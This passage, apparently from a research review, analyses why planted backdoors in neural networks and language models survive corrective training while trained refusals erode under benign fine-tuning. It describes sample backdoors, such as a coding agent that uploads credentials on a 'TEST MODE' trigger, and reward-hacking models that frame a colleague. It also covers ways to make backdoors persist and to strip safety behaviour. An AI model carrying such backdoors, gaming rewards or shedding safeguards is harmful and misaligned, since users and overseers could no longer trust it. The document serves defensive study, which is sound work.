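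The misalignment is hard to reproduce reliably. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the first part of the experiment with openly available models. Many models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment varied. One Olmo model with 7 billion weights had an overall misalignment score of 12.8 percent, largely because it framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials on one test. With a different setup, a GPT-OSS model with 120 billion weights learned to cheat but showed little additional misalignment. Anthropic's result on safety training may therefore not carry over to other models.

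### How much missing coverage explains

Studies that varied what the corrective data covered mostly fit the explanation that planted behaviors survive when the data lacks examples that elicit them. Penalizing the behavior on near misses left the response to the real trigger intact, training on German questions weakened a switch to German, and training on agentic prompts corrected agentic misbehavior. All of these results can be explained without assuming a weight direction that gradients can't change.

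If coverage means only that the trigger or the relevant situation appears in the data, it leaves a lot unexplained. Training on harmless examples removed a backdoor that none of them triggered, and training on pirate talk suppressed another. A broader definition would say that data cover a behavior whenever they train parts of the network that the behavior also uses. That explanation is plausible, but it makes coverage a claim about gradient overlap, which the attack success rate (ASR) can't measure.

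The Llama 8B model from the replication whose backdoor survived ordinary corrective training would be a good test case for the two explanations, and its weights are public. A researcher could fine-tune one copy on prompts that include the marker, paired with normal answers, and another copy on the same prompts without the marker. If the backdoor response disappeared only in the first copy, missing examples would be enough to explain its earlier survival. If it persisted in both, even after the loss on the marked prompts had produced large gradients, that would be the first strong evidence for the sheltering hypothesis. The researcher would then need to train the first copy further on unmarked prompts to see whether the backdoor returns, which would mean it had not been removed.

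## Experiments that relate survival to gradients

The attack success rate (ASR) measures whether a behavior survived further training, but not why. A few studies measured ASR and also examined the gradients, curvature or weights of the same networks. These studies are the closest existing tests of the sheltering hypothesis.

### Neurons that clean data leave inactive

In the last convolutional layer of their backdoored face and speech networks, Liu and colleagues found neurons that responded to triggered inputs but had almost no output on clean ones. If such a neuron is always inactive on clean data, its weights have no gradient, so clean fine-tuning leaves them unchanged.

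Pruning removes these neurons instead of retraining them. Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons in the layer by their average output on clean inputs and deleted the least active first, stopping once accuracy had dropped by more than 4 percent. The backdoors failed abruptly after 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons were deleted. Fine-pruning adds fine-tuning on clean data, which restores the lost accuracy and can weaken what remains of the backdoor.

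| Network | ASR before | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

In the table, only the traffic-sign network behaved as the inactive-neuron account predicts. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor, even though that backdoor used visibly inactive neurons. Under the account, fine-tuning should have worked better on the speech backdoor when the attacker forced it onto neurons that clean inputs also activate, but the ASR after fine-tuning was 52 percent, compared with 44 percent without that change. One possible reason is that a neuron with a low average output may still be active on some clean inputs and receive gradients from them. Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor by changing weights elsewhere in the network.

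Later work found that many backdoors don't depend on inactive neurons. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested defenses on a classifier of small photographs. Pruning alone left seven of eight backdoors working on more than 97 percent of triggered images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about ten points. Across ten attacks, the average attack success rate was 96 percent before any defense, 39 percent after clean fine-tuning and 22 percent after fine-pruning. Against two of the ten, fine-pruning did much worse than fine-tuning alone.

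### Small gradients everywhere

Zhu and her coauthors also checked whether the neurons involved in a backdoor receive unusually small gradients, as the sheltering hypothesis would suggest. They used an attack that blends a faint fixed picture into each image, and fine-tuned the network for 100 epochs on a clean sample 5 percent the size of the training set. The attack success rate fell only from 98 to 82 percent. They then ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their output, and compared these neurons' gradients on the first batch of clean images.

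The gradients were tiny for all the neurons, with no clear difference between those the trigger affected most and those it affected least. The network already classified the clean images well, so fine-tuning had almost nothing to correct and barely changed any weights. In this case the backdoor survived without any special protection. But the measurement covers only one layer, one attack and one batch, and the size of a gradient doesn't show whether it points in a direction that would weaken the backdoor.

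Zhu and colleagues removed the backdoors using the same clean images but a different training method, a form of sharpness-aware minimization. This method briefly shifts the weights to raise the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The shift was larger for larger weights, which tended to belong to neurons involved in the backdoor. Those neurons now received the larger gradients, and the average ASR across the ten attacks fell to 2.5 percent with no loss of average accuracy. So training on clean data could change the weights that carried these backdoors. This also counts against the strict missing-examples explanation, because no training image contained a trigger.

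### Strength and compatibility in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues measured gradient overlap directly in their coding agents, which upload a credentials file when they encounter the "TEST MODE" comment. They defined two quantities, using the loss $L_b$ that measures the backdoor and its gradient $G_b$:

$$S = -\log(L_b + \epsilon), \qquad C = \frac{G_b^\top G_c}{\|G_b\|}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $G_c$ is the gradient of benign training. The strength $S$ is high when the model gives the malicious command a probability very close to 1. The compatibility $C$ is the component of the benign gradient along the backdoor's gradient. By the first-order rule, a benign training step strengthens the backdoor if $C$ is positive and weakens it if $C$ is negative.

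The two quantities are easier to interpret in terms of logits. If the malicious command leads its only plausible rival by $g$ logits and $g$ is large, then $L_b \approx e^{-g}$, so $S$ is approximately equal to $g$. The backdoor's gradient is then about $-e^{-g}\nabla g$, and a plain gradient step on benign data changes the lead by

$$\Delta g \approx \eta\,\|\nabla g\|\,C .$$

Strength is therefore the backdoor's initial lead, and compatibility helps determine how quickly benign training increases or reduces it.

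The researchers trained three models of different sizes and tested each on 100 triggered prompts:

| Weights in the model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Compatibility was negative in all three models, so benign gradients acted against these ordinary backdoors from the start, even though no benign example contained the comment. The 7-billion-weight model had the strongest backdoor, the least negative compatibility and the highest survival. Either the backdoor's strength or its compatibility could explain the higher survival, and three models are too few to separate their effects.

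Reinforcement learning barely changed the ASR, but this doesn't show that the remaining behavior was protected, because this stage was much gentler than the supervised one. It used a learning rate of 0.0000005 for 150 steps, compared with 0.00005 for 3,000 steps, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was about 2,000 times smaller. Adam would typically move a weight by less than 0.0001 over the whole run, so rounding could hide many of the changes. The training did have some effect, since the 7-billion-weight agent went from solving 6.7 percent of its benchmark tasks to 9 percent.

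In a second test, Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work. The largest model's ASR rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, while the 7-billion-weight model's ASR stayed at 2 percent. The test used only 100 prompts, so the increase of six successes could easily be due to chance.

### New data resume the erosion

The backdoor that remained after supervised training could also be largely removed by training on new records. Zhan and colleagues first trained the 7-billion-weight model for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, which it had already seen almost five times, and the ASR fell only from 20 to 17 percent. A further 800 updates on those records, starting from a model saved near the end of that run, left it at 16 percent. But 3,100 updates on 4,871 records that the model had never seen reduced it to 2 percent.

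A model that has nearly memorized its training records gets small gradients from them, whatever directions the backdoor depends on. New records produce larger gradients, and the backdoor began to erode again when the model was trained on them. This matches what Zhu and colleagues saw in their image classifier. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the new records were of failed repair attempts and the old ones were of successful repairs. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the result, since an equally long run on the old records had little effect.

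In this experiment, the ASR leveled off because the training data had stopped providing much of a signal. A developer who sees such a plateau might mistakenly conclude that the rest of the behavior lies in weights that training can't reach.

### Near-zero overlap does not guarantee survival

Zhan and colleagues studied the two factors separately by making variants of one backdoored model that differed in strength and compatibility. They gave each variant the same benign supervised training at least twice. In one group, compatibility stayed between −0.009 and 0.008 while strength varied. The ASR after training ranged from 23 percent for the weakest variants to 95 percent for the strongest.

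Some of these variants lost most of their initial success during the run even though their overlap was close to zero at the first step, so near-zero overlap at the start is not enough to protect a backdoor. The weakest variants did not start out with a low ASR, since the lowest strength in the experiment was 2.25, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.9 for the malicious command. This result is consistent with the first-order rule, which holds only near the starting weights.

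The strongest variants may have eroded just as much, because a large lead in logits can shrink considerably before the ASR falls. High survival at near-zero compatibility is therefore not evidence that the weights behind the behavior stayed the same.

Compatibility also mattered. In two other groups, where strength stayed nearly constant (12.8 to 13.0 in one and 14.5 to 14.8 in the other), the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. Attackers can exploit such differences deliberately. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors in small language models that kept 99 to 100 percent of their initial success through two rounds of clean fine-tuning.

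The differences between the survival rates in Zhan and colleagues' comparison deserve more weight than the exact rates, because these runs used an earlier division of the data in which some records appeared in more than one set. Under that division, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model kept an ASR of 40 percent after supervised training, twice the rate under the stricter division.

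Zhan and colleagues caution that their local analysis doesn't predict the effects of reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that their variants separate strength from compatibility only approximately, so it remains uncertain how much each contributes causally. Compatibility is also limited as a test of sheltering because it is a single number for the whole network. It can be near zero because benign gradients hardly touch the weights that the backdoor uses, or because benign training strengthens the backdoor through some weights and weakens it through others. Only the first case would be sheltering, and the two could develop very differently as training continues.

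### Conflicting evidence on curvature

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat et al., 2024) reports that backdoored image classifiers had much sharper losses than clean ones. For four attacks, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, was between 564 and 716 before any defense. After a defense that prunes sensitive neurons, it was between 8 and 11, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 6 to 9 percent. After the paper's own method, which penalizes curvature during clean fine-tuning, the eigenvalue was below 3 and the ASR was below 3 percent.

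These figures don't establish that backdoors sit in sharp directions, where training would easily change them. The largest eigenvalue describes only the sharpest direction in the whole network, and the backdoor may not depend on that direction. The drop in curvature may not have removed the backdoors either. When Karim and colleagues removed the curvature penalty and adjusted only the singular values of each matrix, the ASR still fell to between 3 and 6 percent in eight attacks. The singular vectors stayed fixed, so the training weakened the backdoors by changing how strongly each matrix acted along its existing directions.

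Other studies report different results on sharpness. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that poisoning barely increased the largest curvature with respect to the weights in a simple digit classifier. It also cites a study in which hand-edited backdoors had Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue that backdoors should lie in directions where the loss on trusted, clean data is flat. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's ordinary answers, and normal testing would probably expose it. They report that this holds in a small network. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that shares sharp directions with ordinary skills and changes them only slightly.

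Keenan and colleagues' detection method gives some indirect evidence from larger models. It makes small random changes to the weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. To a first approximation, this correlation measures gradient overlap, with extra weight on flat directions. In several language models, the correlation was weak enough for backdoored inputs that the method could distinguish them from clean ones very reliably. If benign fine-tuning data resemble the trusted inputs, the fine-tuning should have a relatively weak effect on such backdoors. Keenan and colleagues used the correlation to detect backdoors, not to predict which ones would survive further training.

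### A direction that the backdoor needs

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the missing test. It identified specific directions on which a backdoor depends in models that describe images and answer questions about them. The attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, a small module that converts image features into a form the language model can use. The model then outputs "you have been hacked lol" when an image contains a trigger.

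The researchers compared the change in the backdoored adapter's weights with the change produced by clean fine-tuning from the same starting point. For each change, they took the five right singular vectors (patterns across a matrix's inputs) with the largest singular values. Most of the vectors in the two sets lay within 30 degrees of each other, but in all six attacks they tried, one vector in the backdoored set was more than 70 degrees from every vector in the clean set.

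Removing that direction's contribution from the weight change reduced the ASR to about zero. Keeping only that direction restored little of the attack, so the backdoor depends on both that direction and others that serve the ordinary task. The singular values of the two weight changes were nearly identical, so an outlier test like Gupta's, which uses only singular values, would not have distinguished the backdoored change from the clean one.

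Yang and colleagues then applied four existing defenses, including clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning, and measured how much of the weight change along these directions remained. Each defense left at least 93 percent of the change's energy, and none reliably removed the backdoor. In this case, the backdoor depends on a few identifiable directions that fine-tuning leaves mostly in place.

That is a large part of what the sheltering hypothesis claims, but a lack of images with the trigger in the fine-tuning data could produce the same result. If the direction mainly encodes the trigger, clean images have almost no component along it, so clean fine-tuning can hardly change how the matrix responds to it, as in the linear network that Kumar and colleagues analyzed. Images with the trigger do have a component along it, so training on them with correct answers should produce a usable gradient. A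 high retention figure also needs to be compared with the figures for other directions, because fine-tuning a model that already performs well might leave 93 percent of the energy along every direction.

None of these studies measured the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of the directions that a backdoor needs, so none shows that the backdoor is localized in the strict sense. The direction that Yang and colleagues found is localized by rank, but it could still involve every weight in the matrix. They also did not measure the curvature along it. Their adapters would be convenient for measuring both the IPR and the curvature, and then for fine-tuning on triggered images with correct answers. If the ASR fell while the energy along the direction stayed high, training would have suppressed the backdoor through other weights. If the ASR and the energy both stayed high despite large errors on the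 triggered images, the result would support sheltering.

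## Why safety training erodes: a test of the same geometry

Some planted behaviors persist through further training, but the refusals that developers train into language models often do not. This contrast offers an independent test of the idea behind sheltering. Ordinary instruction data contains neither harmful requests nor backdoor triggers, so one might expect its gradients to have little effect on refusals or backdoors. If small gradient overlap were enough to protect a behavior, refusals should survive benign fine-tuning too.

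In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 256 extra examples of refusing. Afterward, neither model answered any harmful request in a standard benchmark. The researchers then trained all the weights on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, which took about 25 updates.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before | After | General knowledge score, before | After |
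|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the knowledge test, so the Llama model lost a good deal of general ability along with its refusals. The Qwen result is easier to interpret because refusals collapsed while general knowledge barely changed. Using about 10,000 refusal examples instead of 256 helped only somewhat, and the models still answered 59.6 and 67.5 percent of the harmful requests after the same fine-tuning.

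Perhaps some of the 100 examples happened to conflict with refusing. To check, Guo and colleagues compared each ordinary example's gradient with the gradient from openly harmful examples, and trained three versions of the Llama model on the 100 least similar. The models still answered 53 to 55 percent of harmful requests, compared with 63 to 83 percent after training on random examples. With a second ranking method, they answered 62 to 71 percent, and one version answered more than it did after training on random examples. Conflicting gradients therefore make the damage worse, but avoiding the worst conflicts doesn't prevent it. The test is limited, however, because even the examples that conflict least may have some overlap with refusing.

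### Why a perpendicular start is not enough

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why fine-tuning can erode refusals even when it starts perpendicular to the weight directions they depend on. Fine-tuning updates aren't random, and they need not stay perpendicular to those directions. The paper also formalizes the argument that high-dimensional geometry would protect refusals if the updates were random. In a space of 3 billion weights, a random direction has on average only one three-millionth of its squared length inside any given set of 1,000 dimensions, so random updates would hardly affect refusals that depended on 1,000 directions.

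Fisher information defines the sensitive directions, along which a small weight change alters the model's refusals most. Sensitivity in this sense differs from gradient overlap. The analysis assumes that the model starts out refusing optimally, so gradient overlap is zero at that point for every fine-tuning task, even a harmful one, and the damage comes from curvature. The same is true of a freshly planted backdoor at its minimum.

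Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Refusals depend on a few directions with high curvature.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along those directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later gradients toward them.

An example with two weights shows how the third part works. Let the fine-tuning loss be $L_c = -y + xy$ and the refusal loss be $L_b = 50x^2$, with both weights starting at zero. The gradient of $L_c$ is $(y,\, x - 1)$, which is $(0, -1)$ at the start, so the first step changes only $y$. Once $y$ reaches 0.1, the slope along $x$ is 0.1, so $x$ moves too. Let $t$ be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, $y \approx t$ and $x \approx -t^2/2$, so the refusal loss is about $12.5\,t^4$, which grows by a factor of 16 when the run is twice as long.

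For the general case, let $g$ be the first fine-tuning gradient and $H_c$ the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The weights move by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 H_c\, g .$$

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second can have a large one. Let $\gamma$ be the length of $H_c g$ within the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of the refusal loss's curvature. If the first gradient is exactly perpendicular, the refusal loss rises by at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$ early in training. (The paper's version of this law has an extra factor for curvature, but its definition of $\gamma$ already includes it.)

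The resulting damage, which Springer and colleagues call inevitable, is inevitable only if the coupling $\gamma$ is above zero. In the example, $x$ would never move without the $xy$ term. The law also doesn't explain a very rapid collapse especially well, since damage from a direct overlap would grow as $t^2$, which is faster at first.

The result still matters for sheltering because it separates two reasons a weight can have zero gradient at the start of fine-tuning. The loss may depend on the weight but have no slope along it at that point, in which case the protection is fragile. Or ordinary data may never activate that part of the network, so the loss doesn't depend on the weight at all. The corresponding row of $H_c$ is then also zero, and this kind of drift can't change the weight. Refusals probably have only fragile protection, since ordinary prompts activate many of the same parts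 of the network.

### What the experiments on collapse measured

Measuring the coupling in a language model would take too much computation, so Springer and colleagues did not do it. They first tested whether refusals depend on few directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and found that a few eigenvalues of the Fisher information were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is guaranteed, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 dimensions. The steep decline within those 100 is better evidence that refusals depend on few directions.

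They then fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets and calculated an overlap score, $\Delta W^\top F\, \Delta W$, from the flattened weight change $\Delta W$ and the Fisher information $F$. When they trained all the weights, data sets of bad medical or financial advice scored high, as did openly harmful data, while most ordinary data sets scored low. With low-rank adapters, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The score also increases with the size of the weight change, even if the direction stays the same, so it partly measures how much the model changed. Because it uses only the final weight change, it can't show whether training started perpendicular and then turned.

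The damage also varied between models. A judge rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all the weights on 100 school mathematics problems raised the average rating from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama 3.2 3B. When an adapter was trained instead, the Llama model's average was 1.10. Refusals sometimes survive benign fine-tuning, contrary to the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

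### Is there a separate safety subspace?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights to test a stricter idea, that some set of weight directions governs safety and nothing else. For each weight matrix, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned chat model's and took the largest singular directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the chat models on either math problems or harmful answers, and measured how much of each update's energy lay in those directions.

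The share of the update along the top alignment directions was about the same for mathematics training and harmful training, and similar to the share along random directions. But keeping only that component improved mathematics more than keeping a random component with the same energy, and after harmful training it made the model more harmful. When the training data mixed mathematics with 20 percent harmful examples, removing those directions from the update reduced both the harm and the mathematical gains.

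The researchers also compared the main subspaces of different updates. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, with dimensions $k_V$ and $k_W$, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)} .$$

The overlap score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.1. The strongest overlap was between the useful and the harmful updates, except in models trained only on safe answers, where it was between the useful and the safety updates. This is not the expected result if safety had its own subspace. Alignment and harmful training should then both change that subspace, in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap strongly.

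*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It treats the difference between the aligned and base models as a single alignment direction and reports that movement perpendicular to it quickly destroys safety. The measurement is narrower than that claim, because it compares the alignment direction only with the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues moved the weights along each direction and recorded how far each model could go before it became unsafe. Llama 2 tolerated 13 times as much movement along the alignment direction as along the harmful one, Qwen 2 tolerated 44 times as much, and Gemma 2 tolerated 67 times as much.

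Almost every direction in a space this large is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and the harmful direction was too. Earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues found that models stay safe under moderate random changes, which are also nearly perpendicular. Harmful fine-tuning is dangerous because of the specific direction in which it moves the model, and the angle between that direction and the alignment direction explains little of the danger.

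These studies define their directions in different ways:

| Source | Directions examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Those along which refusals are most sensitive | Movement along them damages refusals |
| *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* | The largest singular directions of aligned minus base | They amplify useful and harmful learning alike |
| Yang and colleagues | The whole difference, aligned minus base | The model tolerates long moves along it |

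Separating these definitions resolves most of the disagreement. Refusals can depend heavily on directions that other abilities also use. Shared directions would even help explain the coupling in Springer's theory, since the loss on ordinary tasks would then depend on the weights behind refusals.

Yang and colleagues add a penalty during training for movement outside the alignment direction. When they trained Llama 2 on mathematics with 10 percent harmful examples, the penalty cut the share of unsafe answers from 56.0 to 14.4 percent, while accuracy rose slightly, from 23.8 to 26.0 percent. This result conflicts with *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, according to which filtering out directions should reduce mathematics performance as much as it improves safety. Timing may explain the difference, because a penalty during training lets the model learn the task along other directions,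 whereas removing part of a finished update gives it no chance to adapt.

### Freezing the parts that matter

Freezing a weight stops gradients from changing it, so freezing experiments can test whether protecting certain weights is enough to preserve a behavior. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found that about 1.3 percent of the neurons and input channels they examined in Llama 2 7B matter for refusing but not for other tasks. Deleting these raised the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) from 10 to 66 percent, while the average score on ordinary tasks fell only from 58.3 to 56.9.

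They then froze these units, along with the most important 6 percent of the units that serve both purposes, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on ordinary instructions. The claim that freezing about 7.5 percent of a model preserves its safety comes from this experiment. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a highly harmful answer.

| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 7.5% frozen | All safety-related units frozen |
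|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Freezing clearly helped, but "preserves" is too strong. On the Alpaca data, it prevented over half of the increase in Llama 2 and less than a fifth of it in Llama 3. The last column is more striking because some erosion still occurred in Llama 2 with roughly 70 percent of the units frozen. Wei and colleagues had less success freezing individual weights, which protected refusals only when the fine-tuning set had 10 examples and they froze more than half of the weights they had identified as important for safety. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

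So a behavior can fade even when the units it depends on stay exactly as they were, which is awkward for the sheltering hypothesis.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) saw something similar in *BLOCK-EM* when they restricted a model's internal activity instead of its weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice, which also made it misbehave on 40 percent of unrelated test prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many separate features, to find 20 features in layer 20 that could both induce and suppress the wider misbehavior. They then added a penalty whenever training pushed one of these features further in the harmful direction.

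After one pass through the data, a strong penalty cut the misbehavior to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 reduced the misbehavior by a similar amount with almost no loss of coherence. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, the misbehavior gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

The misbehavior returned even with the later layers frozen, so changes to those layers weren't needed. Replacing the activity at layer 20 with that of the original model, token by token, eliminated the misbehavior, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer. A new search there found other features that could drive the misbehavior, and blocking them along with the original 20 kept it consistently lower. Training had apparently bypassed the original features. Because the training data kept pushing the model toward bad advice,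 the experiment tests preventing a behavior from forming, not removing an established one.

### Refusals that return quickly

Fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing may leave much of the mechanism for refusing intact. Guo and colleagues reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered to zero again with only 10 safety examples after the 100-example training, and with 50 after training on 5,000 ordinary examples. When they decoded the model's intermediate layers into words, the scores of typical refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores of words that begin a helpful answer rose higher.

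Their other evidence is weaker. They copied the final layer's activity from the refusing model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusing, and concluded that the last layer controls the switch. But the model computes its next word directly from that activity, so copying it had to restore nearly all of the preference. They also found that fine-tuning made the refusal loss 11.2 times as sharp in one of the last layer's matrices, compared with 1.2 times for a science quiz. They see this sharpening as part of the cause of the erosion, but it could equally be a result. Their measure uses gradients toward the refusal, which grow when the refusal becomes less likely.

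Sudden collapse may not need a special geometry. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how the probability $p$ of an acceptable answer changes during fine-tuning. Each step's effect contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so an otherwise identical step has about 250 times as much effect when the model refuses half the time as when it refuses 99.9 percent of the time. The theory also predicts that a behavior reverses more easily when its answers are all alike, as with stock refusals, and that a model relearns lost alignment faster than it first learned it. Experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment showed the faster relearning.

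### Broad refusals and narrow triggers

In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the size of the push depends on how much the gradients of training prompts and test prompts overlap. Refusals and backdoors probably differ most in this overlap. A chat model must choose between answering and refusing on every prompt, and every benign example trains it to answer. The data therefore train the choice that refusing depends on, even though they contain no harmful requests, much as German questions with English answers weakened a backdoor that switched languages.

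Harmfulness is also a matter of degree. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is worded like a violent request, so learning to answer it could make a model more willing to answer violent requests. Nothing in ordinary data closely resembles a random string of characters, so Springer's drift can't change weights that only the string activates. The behavior the string triggers can still erode through shared weights, as it probably did in the coding agents.

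*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites fragile refusals and persistent backdoors together as evidence that alignment training is shallow. It mentions one explanation, that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining. Reversion alone can't explain why refusals erode while backdoors persist, since both often enter the model after pretraining. A more promising explanation is how often ordinary inputs trigger each behavior, but none of these studies varied that frequency while keeping the model and training data the same.

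The erosion of refusals is therefore evidence against a general rule that small initial overlap protects a behavior. It is much weaker evidence about a behavior that only a rare trigger produces, as long as the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger.
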